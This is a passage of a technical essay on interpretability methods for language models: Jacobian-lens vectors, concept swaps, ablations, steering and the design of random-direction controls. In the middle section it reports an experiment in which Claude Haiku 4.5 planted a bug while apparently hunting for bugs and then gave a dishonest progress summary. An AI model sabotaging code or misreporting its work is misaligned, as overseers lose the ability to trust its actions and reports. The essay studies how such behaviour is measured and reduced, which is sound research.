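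This weakens a swap twice. If an activation contains 10 units of one of the 24 meanings, its inner product with the unit lens vector is only about 2. Removing those 2 units reduces the relevant meaning by 2 × 0.2, or about 0.4 units out of 10. The edit is too small, and most of it changes irrelevant meanings. Real meanings overlap and aren't equally common, so the loss will usually be smaller.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a more general formula for what a lens vector mixes together:

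$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle u_i, w_q\rangle\, v_i$$

The averaged Jacobian acts as a set of channels. Channel i responds to direction $v_i$ in the activation and produces direction $u_i$ at the output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The lens vector $j_q$ for token q is a weighted sum of the input directions $v_i$, with more weight on strong channels whose output direction is close to the token's unembedding row $w_q$. Channels that have the same effect in most contexts stay strong after averaging, while effects that point in different directions partly cancel. Because $j_q$ combines these channels, it need not represent a single meaning.

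Common words tend to have more senses, so a word's frequency could account for part of the correlation. Zahedi and colleagues don't report a comparison that separates the effect of frequency from that of the number of senses.

Two of their examples show that the choice of layer also matters. The first prompt asks for the opposite of "undue", which is "due". At layer 12, the J-lens shows formatting marks for both "undue" and the intended replacement, "rural", and the swap fails. By layer 18, it shows "undue", "carelessness" and "unduly" for "undue", and "countryside", "rural" and "farmland" for "rural". Replacing "undue" with "rural" at s = 4 then makes the model answer "urban". This works only at layers 18 to 20, because from layer 21 onward, later tokens have already received the relevant information from the word's position.

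The second example replaces "comfortable" with "unfold", whose opposite is "fold". The J-lens shows formatting marks for both words at layer 12, and "comfortable" doesn't enter its top five until layer 23. By then an edit at that position is too late, and the model keeps answering "uncomfortable" whichever layer is edited. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that context settles the meaning of such words at around layer 16, which leaves only a few layers for a swap. Out of 100 pairs of opposites, the J-lens swap succeeded for only one, "undue" and "rural".

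### Concepts spread over several tokens

Most vocabularies contain separate tokens for "limit", "Limit" and "limits", and more for the same word in other languages. The model may use one direction for all of them. In a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude's activations, Gurnee and colleagues found a feature that responds to numerical limits, including phrases such as "strictly positive". The J-lens's top tokens for this feature include all three English forms and the accented "lím". Several lens vectors lie partly along the concept's direction, but none of them is that direction.

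This is why the swap in the Chinese prompt about the opposite of "small" exchanged both "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer". An example shows what swapping only "big" and "long" could leave behind. Suppose the activation is 3 times the unit vector for "big" plus 2 times the unit vector for "bigger". Let the cosine be 0.5 between "big" and "bigger", 0.5 between "long" and "longer", and zero between vectors from different pairs. The activation's inner products with the four vectors are then as follows.

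| Edit | "big" | "bigger" | "long" | "longer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap "big" and "long" | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Swap both pairs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |

After the single swap, "big" seems to be gone, but 1.5 of the original 3.5 units remain along the "bigger" vector. A later layer that responds to "bigger" could still make the model more likely to answer with the Chinese word for "big". The more the two vectors overlap, the less remains, so single-token swaps can still work when a concept has several names.

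In this prompt the J-lens also showed the Chinese word for "big". The researchers did not swap that word, but the answer still changed. The model may have been deriving the Chinese word from the English ones, or the Chinese word's vector may overlap with the English words' vectors.

Which language to look for depends on how the model was trained. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and used the logit lens to compare the next Chinese token with its English translation. In the early layers neither token scored better than chance, but from layer 17 to layer 31 the English token scored clearly higher. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, Chinese dominated the middle layers even when the text was English. Edits that used English words also had the expected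 effects on text in other languages, so the English readouts are not merely a by-product of training.

Wu and colleagues found that BLOOM, a model trained on a more even mixture of languages, had more similar activations for a sentence and its translation than for unrelated sentences. Yet in the middle layers, the tokens closest to these activations were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. A model can therefore represent the same content in two languages at layers where the logit lens shows no word for it in either.

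Ablations can also leave copies of a concept behind, so one experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 removed a whole family of words. Gurnee and colleagues trained the model to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in its J-lens readouts. In one test, the model had planted a bug while apparently searching for software bugs, and then had to summarise its progress. Training reduced its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the lens vectors for 176 related words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

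On a second honesty test, ablating 63 words undid only part of the improvement. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining improvement may depend on words missing from their list or on changes that the J-lens doesn't capture. But with a long enough list, the lens vectors could cover nearly the whole activation, and the edit would no longer be specific to one concept.

### How the choice of words affects the results

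The main comparisons of lenses use concepts that suit the lenses. Gurnee and colleagues and Zahedi and colleagues used only single-token words, and Wu and colleagues used only words that one token reliably identifies, even if that token is just the start of the word. These choices are reasonable, because otherwise there would often be no vector to test. But they mean that the success rates apply only to concepts that one token can identify, not to everything a model represents.

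Suppose swaps succeed for 70% of concepts with single-token names and 10% of the others. If 60% of the concepts in a task have single-token names, the overall success rate is 46%, but a study restricted to those concepts would report 70%. Excluding ambiguous words would raise the reported rate further. Countries, which appear in many of these experiments, usually have short names and one dominant meaning.

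The selection also affects comparisons with learned directions. A probe for Tchaikovsky can be trained from labelled activations regardless of how many tokens his name takes. If the control is the lens vector for "tch", the probe may do better only because the control isn't a vector for Tchaikovsky. A fair comparison should report single-token and multi-token concepts separately and use something like a template vector as the control for multi-token names.

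Tokenizers also differ in how many tokens they use for a concept. In the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, 81% of the intermediate concepts take two tokens in Gemma 3, compared with 71.5% in Llama 3.1, where more take three or four. A comparison between models should therefore use words that are single tokens in all of them. Choosing single written words does not ensure this, since 37% of the concepts in this set were single written words that the tokenizers split.

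### Checks to make before editing

The easiest check is to count the tokens in the concept's name. The name should have a space before it, as in running text, because the same letters without the space may be a different token or several tokens.

Ambiguity is harder to detect from the word alone. Zahedi and colleagues recommend applying the J-lens at the word's own token and checking that the word appears in the readout. If the word is an intermediate concept that is absent from the prompt, such as "spider", this check needs a second prompt that names it. The word must become readable before later tokens have copied the information they use from that position. The replacement word should be checked too. In their data, the worse the J-lens ranked the old word at its own token, the less the swap's change resembled the change made by copying the whole activation (rank correlation −0.62 across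 100 pairs).

With a second prompt, the researcher can also check more directly whether the lens vector suits the concept, by subtracting the original activation from the one a copy would insert and applying the lens to the difference. If the vector suits the concept, the new word should rank near the top. At layer 12 of Gemma, the new country was in the top five for 65% of country pairs. The new word ranked about 1,100th for opposites and 2,100th for translations, so a researcher could have predicted that those swaps would fail.

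To find a concept spread over several tokens, researchers need to look past the first entry in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues similarly told an AI agent using the J-lens to investigate transcripts to look for a family of related words instead of one exact term. Rebuilding the activation from a few lens vectors usually gives a less repetitive list than ranking every token separately, but the shorter list may keep "big" and drop "bigger". The ranked list is therefore better for finding the variants to include in a swap.

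## What a successful or failed swap shows

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's count of legs from 8 to 6. A researcher who concludes that the model ordinarily uses its "spider" representation to count legs is assuming four further things:

1. The new answer came from the animal, not from a number that the lens vector for "ant" happens to carry.
2. The edit acted on later layers in the way that an ordinary activation about ants would.
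3. The model uses the concept for this task at the tokens and layers where the researcher edited it.
4. The result holds for animals in general and not only for this pair.

The swap could have succeeded even if any one of these were false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Whether the vector carries the answer

The lens vectors for "spider" and "8" may overlap, in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would also remove some "8" and insert some "6". If this overlap caused the changed answer, swapping the animals should take effect no earlier than swapping the answers directly. But Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of intermediates took effect earlier than swaps of answers by about 17 percent of the model's depth, or about four of the 25 evenly spaced layers they sampled.

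This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the hidden answer alone changes the model's output, but it doesn't show that the animal alone changes it. Suppose the new answer needs 4 units of support to become the output, and the swap supplies 3 through the animal in early layers and 2 through the hidden answer in later layers. The effect would begin early, as it did in the study, but without the hidden answer the swap would supply too little support to change the output. The comparison also covers only successful swaps.

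Another gap is that middle layers may represent "six legs" along a direction other than the lens vector for "6". If the "ant" vector overlaps with that direction, swapping it will have an early effect that swapping "8" for "6" can't match. A more direct test would remove the component of the swap's direction that lies along the line from "8" to "6", then repeat the swap. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.2, this shortens the edit by only 2%, so a large fall in the success rate would mean that the removed answer component had contributed to the original swap's success.

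The arithmetic prompt gives better evidence than the timing. Replacing the intermediate value 42 with 63 produced 70, while replacing 21 with 63 produced 133, and no single hidden answer can explain both results. The depths at which the values appear are also consistent with step-by-step calculation. In Opus 4.5, 21 reaches the top of the J-lens readout at around layer 71 on the percentage scale, 42 follows about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reaches the top only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also copied activations between prompts and found that the same depths mattered for the result.

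### Changing how the model has to answer

Researchers can also keep the edit fixed and change the form of the answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with activation pushes in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They described a behaviour in a setting, such as cooking on a boat, to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to label the behaviour taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). The right answer is "expected" for a chef and "taboo" for an engineer.

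For each pair of labels, they averaged the difference between the activations just before the answer and used the result as a steering vector. They then gave the letters new meanings and added the same vector. If the vector represents the judgment "expected", it should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected", but if it represents the letter C, it should still favour C. The table gives the average shifts in log likelihood, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

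| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original meanings, the shift towards the old letter equals the shift towards the old judgment by definition, so the usual test could not have revealed the problem. Under every other assignment, the vector moved the models more towards the old letter than towards the old judgment, and under two of these it moved the models away from the old judgment. The component along the directions that most affect the letters' scores accounted for only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but 96.3% of its effect on the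 letters. When Gao and colleagues instead took the vector from the end of the description, before the model had seen the options, the effect on the letters fell by 98%.

The result doesn't hold for every model and dataset. In a wider test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the judgment more than the letter. On a dataset of everyday actions rated bad, ok or good, the average result favoured the judgment under all five reassignments.

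Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. A refusal vector considerably raised the score of the refusing option but did not increase refusals in free text. They also tried replacing the answers with code words such as "dax", but the models decoded these correctly only 71% and 75% of the time, so the researchers set those results aside. Any test that changes the answer format needs this check, because a swap can't produce the right code word if the model can't match code words to answers.

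Swaps of lens vectors are less exposed to this problem because lens vectors aren't derived from multiple-choice prompts, but they should still be tested for it. In one example from the Claude study, the model sees a history of choices between A and B that ends in A. In the prompt, the last outcome made the model either happy or sad, and the model has to repeat its choice or switch. The J-lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch" accordingly, and exchanging the vectors for these words between the two prompts flips the model's choice. But because the history ends in A, "switch" always means B, so the vectors might carry the letter instead of the strategy. A history that ends in B would separate the two, because "switch" would then mean A.

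Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to a change of format. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage broken into lines of equal width and asked for the width in characters. The model answered 46, but after they swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, it answered 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it, without writing a number. Across 11 passages, the answers to both questions reliably followed the swap. The edit therefore seems to have changed a number that the model still had to turn into a letter.

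Changing the answer format can show whether the swapped representation encodes a meaning or only the word or letter that expresses it, but not whether that meaning is "ant" or the number 6, because a model that has computed 6 can express it in any format. To tell those two apart, the researcher needs a question whose answer doesn't depend on the number of legs, such as whether the animal is an insect.

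### Edits that open an unused route

A swap can change the answer only if the activations for the two concepts differ along the direction and moving along it affects the output. A misleading direction can meet both conditions because one of its components meets the first and a different component meets the second.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, c), and is (1, 0) on spider prompts and (−1, 0) on ant prompts. The first number tracks the animal, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use c, and a negative c makes the model answer "6", but c is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The spider and ant activations have different coordinates along the direction (1, 1) because of a. Replacing the spider activation's coordinate with the ant's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the negative c makes the model answer "6". Copying the whole activation from an ant prompt gives (−1, 0) and leaves the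 answer at "8". A researcher should be suspicious when swapping one coordinate changes the answer but copying the whole activation does not.

The danger is greatest when someone finds a direction by searching for one that makes swaps succeed, because the search can exploit a component like c. Fabien searched GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a gender direction such that exchanging coordinates between sentences like "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" also exchanged the model's predictions. The direction also worked on French sentences and on harder sentences than those used to find it. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the method, which did much worse on web text with the pronouns and names exchanged automatically. Ablating the direction also did not consistently reduce gender bias on benchmarks. Success on similar sentences doesn't show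 whether such a search found a real gender direction, an unused route or a mixture of both.

Lens vectors are partly protected against misleading swap results because they are not fitted to the prompts under test. J-lens vectors are also averages of effects on the output, so they should contain little of any component that later layers ignore. However, they can still contain a lot of a component that ordinary prompts never activate.

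For example, in the invented model with h = (a, b, c), the activation is (1, 1, 0) on spider prompts and (−1, −1, 0) on ant prompts, and later layers compute the margin of "8" over "6" as 2b + 5c. If the two animals' lens vectors have equal lengths and differ along (0, 2, 5), the margin's weights on a, b and c, the swap turns (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0.72, −0.69). The margin goes from 2 to −2, its value on an ant prompt, but 86% of the change comes from c, which is 0 in every ordinary run.

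One can reply that nothing has gone wrong here, because the residual stream has no built-in coordinates and so b and c have no special status. If later layers use only the sum 2b + 5c, which is 2 for spiders and −2 for ants, then the swap exchanges the values the model uses. Dividing the direction into a part that varies and a part that doesn't depends on the researcher's choice of axes, and some choices could make a good direction look like an illusion.

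I find this reply convincing only if everything above the edit treats b and c alike.

If one layer uses b to look up the number of legs while another uses c to write "6" directly, the swap bypasses the lookup, so its success is not evidence that the lookup takes place. Comparing the later layers after the swap with the same layers on a real ant prompt would help, because they should respond similarly if the edit works through the model's ordinary computation. Holding c at 0 during the swap is not a fair test, because in the example b would fall only to 0.72, the margin would be 1.45, and the answer would stay at 8, even though b is the number that ordinary runs depend on.

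The two-hop prompts about capitals may contain a real case. For American cities, Zahedi and colleagues found that the state became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the capital in 92% of items, which is expected if the model first finds the state and then its capital. For cities elsewhere, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of items. They note that a memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern. Yet swapping the country at the city's token produced the new country's capital in 98% of pairs, a slightly higher success rate than swapping the state had for American cities.

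The model may look up the country and the capital in parallel and still rely on the country. But the swap may instead have activated a route that the model has but doesn't normally need for these cities. The swap inserted the new country at four times the old one's strength. Suppose this gave the new capital 5 units of support, while the memorised link gave the old capital 3. The new capital would win even though the ordinary answer didn't depend on the country. Ablating the country at the same token would help distinguish these cases. If the model still gave the right capital, it did not need the country.

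### Readable at two tokens, used at one

A swap's result is also evidence about the token position where the swap is made. On these prompts, swapping the state or country at the city's token worked in 92% of American pairs and 98% of the others. At the last token, it worked in at most 8% and 22%, respectively, even though the same word is readable there.

The readouts alone would not have revealed this difference. At the city's token, the J-lens ranked the state in its top five from a median of layer 7, and the country from layer 15. As a control, Zahedi and colleagues looked for a state that belonged to another item, and it never entered the top five, so the readout was specific to the city. At the last token, the wrong state was in the top five for at most 16% of items at any layer, so that readout was mostly specific too. Both readouts were good evidence that the state was present, but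 only one was a good guide to where the model computes the capital.

Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the last token made the model answer "California", so the direction does affect the output there, as a candidate for the next word. The model's errors also suggest this. It answered only 25 of the 46 American prompts and 30 of the 51 others correctly, and most of its errors named the intermediate place instead of the final answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa. At the last token, the state therefore seems to compete with its capital as the next word.

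The same direction can also have different effects at different depths. In the forbidden-country experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, ablating the direction in the earlier layers made the model worse at avoiding the country's name but barely changed its ability to give the name on request. Ablating it in the later layers made the model less likely to say the name under either instruction. A swap across the whole band of layers combines these effects, so its success doesn't show which one mattered.

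### One concept, several tasks

The model may also use a representation for one task but not for another. In the experiment with Spanish passages, replacing the "Spanish" representation with the "French" one changed the model's answer when it had to name the language. It also changed answers that depended on the language, from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and from the peseta to the franc. The swap did not affect how the model continued the passage or whether it detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

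Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences changed to match the swapped-in concept on essentially every trial, while its outputs on the other two tasks barely changed. The J-lens readout did not show this difference.

The negative half of this result is weaker than the positive half, because the edit left the passage unchanged. The line-width experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the swap covered every position. There, too, the swap had no effect on one task: when the model had to continue the passage, it kept breaking lines at the original width.

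The line-width result has a different weakness. No number words or two-digit numbers appeared in the readout while the model was continuing the text, so the swap had little to exchange. The stronger evidence is that the model wraps its lines correctly while the lens shows no count, so it must track the width in some other form. A cleaner test of non-use would choose a concept that is clearly readable during the task and swap it at every position.

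Gurnee and colleagues also tested a much broader edit on several tasks. At each token, they ablated the ten most active lens vectors over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest range, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, while scores on tasks such as classifying sentiment and extracting an answer from a passage hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working. This is evidence that two-hop answers depend on something along these directions in ordinary runs. It doesn't identify which concept they depend on, so it can support a swap result but not replace it.

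### Explaining a failed swap

If a swap leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not use the concept, but four other explanations are at least as common a worry:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The edit was too weak | The new answer rises in the ranking, and a longer edit puts it on top |
| The edit was at the wrong layer or token | Copying the whole activation there also changes nothing |
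| The lens vector misses the concept | The copy works, but even a long swap doesn't |
| Other copies of the concept remain | Each swap lowers the margin, and only swapping all copies changes the answer |
| The model doesn't use the concept | The concept is readable, but no well-aimed edit to it has an effect |

The last explanation is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out the other four. Checking the second is easiest, since that only requires copying an activation.

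A study that counts only changed answers can easily miss copies of the concept that remain after a swap. Suppose the old answer's margin over the new one is 8, with 2 from the rest of the prompt, 3 from the concept's lens direction and 3 from another direction that represents the same concept. Swapping the concept along one direction changes that direction's contribution from 3 to −3, which lowers the margin to 2 and leaves the answer unchanged.

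| What the edit exchanges | Margin of the old answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Lens direction only | 2 |
| Other direction only | 2 |
| Both | −4 |

Neither single swap changes the answer, but each lowers the margin from 8 to 2, which shows that the model uses both directions equally. A study that reports only success rates would record both swaps as failures.

Models seem to represent some properties in more than one form. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, the word "Python" became much more prominent in the J-lens readout. The instruction hardly changed the reading of a linear probe for Python code, from which they had removed the part that lens vectors could reconstruct, though real Python code did change it. A past-tense sentence produced the reverse pattern, shifting the matching probe for tense by six standard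 deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Swapping a lens vector in such cases could leave the other form intact, and later layers might still use that form.

### The undecided case of number words

None of the 48 swaps of number words succeeded at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers entirely outside the lens directions, or that its representation of them may not line up with the lens vectors for the number tokens. Number words were also only weakly present along their lens vectors, so the edits were small, which may explain the failures.

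In other experiments, swaps did work for the computed values 21 and 42 and for line widths, so the lens vectors for numbers can be effective. In the arithmetic prompt, swaps failed for 4 and 17, which the prompt supplied. The number words whose swaps failed also appeared in their prompt. The model may therefore use a different form for numbers it has read than for numbers it has computed. This is only a pattern across two experiments, and it can't be a rule for all concepts, because the countries also appeared in the prompt and their swaps worked.

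A researcher could next take a prompt such as "The number that comes after four is" and replace the activation at "four" with the one at "seven" from an otherwise identical prompt, trying each layer in turn. The swap must work at the bottom of the network, because replacing the activation there amounts to changing the word in the prompt, so the informative layers are those where the swap fails.

If the copy fails at those layers too, later tokens have already received the number from that position, and the swap came too late. If the copy works, the activation at "four" still matters. The researcher would then divide the difference between the two activations into the part that lies along the lens vectors for "four" and "seven" and the rest, and insert each part separately. If the first part works where the original swap did not, the original swap was probably too weak. If only the rest works,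 the lens vectors miss what the model uses. If both parts are necessary, the model probably combines several forms of the number.

Even this would not distinguish between Gurnee and colleagues' two interpretations, because both predict that the copy and the rest will work. To distinguish between them, the researcher needs to learn a better direction for each number from examples and test it on several questions about that number. If one learned direction changed the answers to all the questions, small numbers would behave like countries, and the problem would be the lens vectors. If each question needed its own direction, the model would more likely handle small numbers through separate routines.

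To show that the model uses the intermediate concept, a successful copy must also be made before the answer is available at the edited position. In late layers, copying an activation into the last token of the Dallas prompt may simply bring in the new capital. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model was using a representation of the U.S. state there that the lens vector for "Texas" had missed.

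### Choosing the pairs

A striking result from one pair of words is weak evidence about a whole category. When Zahedi and colleagues tried 100 word replacements on prompts that ask for an opposite, only replacing "undue" with "rural" produced the new word's opposite. Someone who had tried only that pair would have wrongly concluded that such replacements generally work. One success in one trial is compatible at the 95% level with any true success rate above 5%. Ten successes in ten trials would raise this lower limit to 74%.

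Choosing which pair to report after seeing the results makes a successful swap weaker evidence. If swaps succeed 10% of the time and a researcher tries ten pairs, there is a 65% chance that at least one will work. Drawing the targets at random before running any swaps prevents this, and Gurnee and colleagues did so within each category for their 50 two-hop prompts. However, pairs that share a concept are not independent. The 48 trials for countries come from only four countries, so they provide less evidence about countries in general than 48 unrelated pairs would.

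Random choice also guards against targets that are too easy. If "6" is already the model's second choice for the number of legs, an edit that only weakens "8" will make the model answer "6". In their test of verbal report, Gurnee and colleagues excluded any target that was already among the model's ten most likely outputs. The same rule would suit two-hop prompts if it were applied to the new answer instead of the new concept.

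The new concept must also imply a different answer. Replacing "dog" with "cat" can't change a correct count of legs, so including such pairs among the targets would lower the success rate even if the swap worked. They are useful as a separate control. Replacing "spider" with "scorpion" should leave the answer at 8. If it often produces 6 instead, then getting 6 after replacing "spider" with "ant" is weak evidence that the model used the concept of an ant.

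## Matching random-direction controls to the edit

Suppose that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, while a random edit of the same length, at the same token and layer, leaves it at 8. Both edits have the same location and length and were applied by the same code, so something about the direction of the swap must explain the new answer. A random-direction control can show only that the direction matters, and it can rule out only properties that the two edits share.

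The swap could still have a larger effect than a random edit for many reasons. Its direction might be one along which activations vary a lot, one that later layers respond to strongly, or one that represents animals in general. A random direction has none of these properties. Gurnee and colleagues found, for example, that J-lens vectors in Claude overlap with the weights of MLP neurons much more than random directions do. An edit along a lens vector could therefore have a larger effect than a random edit of the same length, whichever word the vector belongs to.

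A random control also can't show what a change in behaviour means. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a learned direction meant to stop two models from agreeing with mistaken users. It used 64 facts, each with one user who got it wrong and one who got it right. Under both scoring methods, steering along this direction raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and method, it also lowered that score when the user was right. This looks more like opposing the user than correcting facts, and a comparison with random directions would not have revealed it.

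### The length of the edit

Gemma 3 4B has d = 2,560. On average, the squared length of an activation h is spread evenly over 2,560 random directions at right angles to each other, so ablating k of them typically moves h by this share of its length:

$$\frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

Ablating one random direction thus removes a component about 2% as long as h, and ablating ten removes one about 6% as long. Ablating one direction shortens h by only 0.02%, because the removed component is at right angles to the rest. A coordinate swap along two random unit vectors reverses one random component, so it moves h twice as far as a single ablation, or about 4% of h's length.

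Single draws vary widely around these typical values. Half of all random pairs would move h by less than 2.7%, and a fifth by less than 1%. The researcher therefore has to rescale each random swap to the right length, because matching the length on average isn't enough.

If a random-direction ablation is rescaled to move h as far as the concept ablation does, it no longer sets the component along that direction to zero. Suppose the component along "spider" is 10% as long as h and the component along a random direction is 2%. To match the spider ablation, the random edit must subtract five times the random component, which leaves −8%. It is best to run both the unscaled control, which matches the operation, and the rescaled control, which matches the length of the edit.

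Lengths should also be given relative to h. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that adding an unscaled concept direction moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length across five Qwen3 models. With unscaled directions, larger models seemed easier to steer. After they fixed the relative length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, no significant trend remained. The effect also rose with the length of the edit and then fell as stronger edits degraded the output, so a comparison at one length may test the real edit before, at or after the length where its effect peaks.

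### Several positions and layers

A swap at every token might move the activation at "webs" by 6% and the one at "the" by 0.3%. A random-direction control that moves both by 3% would be too weak at "webs" and too strong at "the". The control's edit has to be the same length as the swap's at every position and layer.

Even that isn't enough if the control uses a fresh random direction at each layer. Lens vectors for the same word often point in similar directions at neighbouring layers, so their displacements add up. If a swap moves h by 1% in the same direction at each of nine layers, the total is 9%. Nine independent random displacements of 1% add up to only about 3%, because most of them are nearly at right angles to each other. (Both figures ignore how the layers themselves respond.)

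A simple way to keep the pattern is to record every displacement δ of the real edit and apply one random rotation Q to all of them:

$$\delta'_{l,t} = Q\,\delta_{l,t}$$

A rotation preserves lengths and angles. If the real edit moves two tokens or two layers in similar directions, the control does too, but the shared direction is random.

This control replays the real edit's displacements. A clamped swap is harder to imitate because its displacement at each layer depends on how the layers below responded to the edit. A closer control clamps the coordinates along the rotated lens vectors. It shifts them from their unedited values by as much as the real swap shifts the coordinates along the original lens vectors.

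### The angle between the pair and the number of directions

Two random vectors with 2,560 entries are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of 0.02 in magnitude. Lens vectors for two animals may have a cosine of 0.5. If the inner products of a pair's two vectors with h differ by 3, the displacement formula for a swap gives a length of 6 at a cosine of 0.5 and 4.2 at a cosine of 0. The random control pair is therefore too weak even if its inner products with h match those of the lens pair.

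Once the lengths are equal, the angle between the two vectors doesn't matter for a single swap along unit vectors. The swap moves the activation parallel to the difference between the vectors, and for a random pair that direction is random whatever the angle. The angle does matter when the researcher clamps both coordinates or swaps several pairs, because those edits depend on a plane or larger subspace rather than a single direction. Rotating all the lens vectors together gives controls that preserve every angle between them.

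The control should also use the same number of directions as the edit. Ablating ten directions sets ten coordinates of h to zero, which a single long random displacement doesn't do.

### Selection

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens vectors at each token. Ten random directions would be a poor match for this edit because they are not chosen for how active they are.

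If a researcher draws 100,000 random unit vectors in d = 2,560 dimensions and keeps the ten with the largest inner products with h, each of the ten will capture 7 to 9% of the length of h, compared with 2% for an unselected vector. Ablating all ten moves h by about 24% of its length, or four times as far as ablating ten unselected vectors, even though neither set is related to a concept.

As a control for a top-ten ablation, the researcher should therefore draw as many random vectors as there are candidate lens vectors, rank them by the same rule at each token, and ablate the top ten. If the lens vectors still capture more of h than the random ones do, the researcher can draw the random vectors from a distribution closer to that of the activations.

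Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They asked whether a model's written reasoning activates the same sparse-autoencoder features as its direct answer. In five models, they ablated the features that were active in both runs and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Ablating the same number of features, chosen at random from those active in only one run, had almost no effect, even when they matched the two edits in length.

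Wang and colleagues then ablated an equal number of the features with the largest activations. This lowered the probability slightly more than ablating the shared features did. Features chosen without regard to the written reasoning thus matter just as much. The two sets may largely overlap, and if they do, the result can't show whether the effect comes from the features being shared or from their being strongly active. Either way, a comparison with random features alone would have made the shared features look more special than they are.

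If the real edit's score is its best across 34 layers, each random direction should also be scored by its best across those 34 layers, because choosing a layer is a form of selection.

### Which directions to draw from

The usual random direction is isotropic, meaning every direction is equally likely. To generate one, the researcher draws d independent numbers from a normal distribution and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Other families of control directions, often called null families, share more properties with the real direction.

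| Family | How to get a direction | What it shares with the real one, besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw from all directions equally | Nothing |
| Main subspace | Mix the few directions along which activations vary most | Large variation in ordinary activations |
| Covariance-matched | Draw a vector with the same covariance as the activations | The typical pattern of variation |
| Label-shuffled | Re-estimate a learned direction after switching random labels | The examples and the method |
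| Unrelated token | Take the lens vector for a word with no bearing on the prompt | The lens and a link to some output word |
| Same category | Take the direction for another concept of the same kind | Most things except the concept |

The second and third families matter because activations don't vary equally in all directions. Suppose activations have a mean of zero and a variance of 100 along each of ten directions and 1 along each of the other 2,550. A typical activation then has a length of about 60. Ablating an isotropic direction typically moves the activation by about 2% of that length, compared with about 9% for a covariance-matched direction and about 17% for a direction within the ten-dimensional subspace. If ablating a concept direction also moves the activation by 9%, the covariance-matched control produces an edit of about the same size without rescaling.

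The covariance-matched family also avoids a problem with isotropic displacements, which lie mostly along directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary. Later layers may barely respond to such a displacement, or may respond in ways they never do in normal use.

Label shuffling works for probes and differences of means but not for lens vectors, which are computed without labels. The nearest equivalent is the unrelated-token control, which gives each word the lens vector of another word chosen at random.

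A control concept from the same category comes closest to testing the claim, but it may be less strongly present in the activation than the edited concept. In Gurnee and colleagues' forbidden-country experiment, for example, the sentence had hinted at France, so the activation presumably contained little of any other country. An edit against "Spain" of the same length as the ablation of "France" would have to subtract more "Spain" than was there. This control is still much better than a random direction because it matches both length and category.

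### What shuffled labels leave in place

Label shuffling seems to be a demanding control because it produces a new direction from the same activations by the same procedure, but with meaningless labels. For each pair of examples, such as a sycophantic answer and a frank one, the researcher randomly chooses which counts as positive, then averages the differences as before.

Luo and colleagues measured how much control directions overlap with the original direction. The original was a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, built from pairs of examples, and they drew 320 control directions from each of three families. Isotropic directions typically had an absolute cosine of 0.014 with the original. Label-shuffled directions typically had an absolute cosine of 0.58, and a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5.

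Suppose, for example, that each of 100 pairs gives a difference of 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along a direction of its own, with all these directions at right angles to one another. The true average is 3 units along the shared direction plus a remainder of length 0.4. If each difference gets a random sign before averaging, the shared parts mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.3 units in one direction or the other, while the remainder still has length 0.4. Rescaled to the length of the true average, this shuffled vector typically has a cosine of about 0.6, positive or negative, with the shared direction.

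Collecting more pairs doesn't help. With 10,000 pairs, the two parts shrink to 0.03 and 0.04, and the ratio is the same. Luo and colleagues give the general formula

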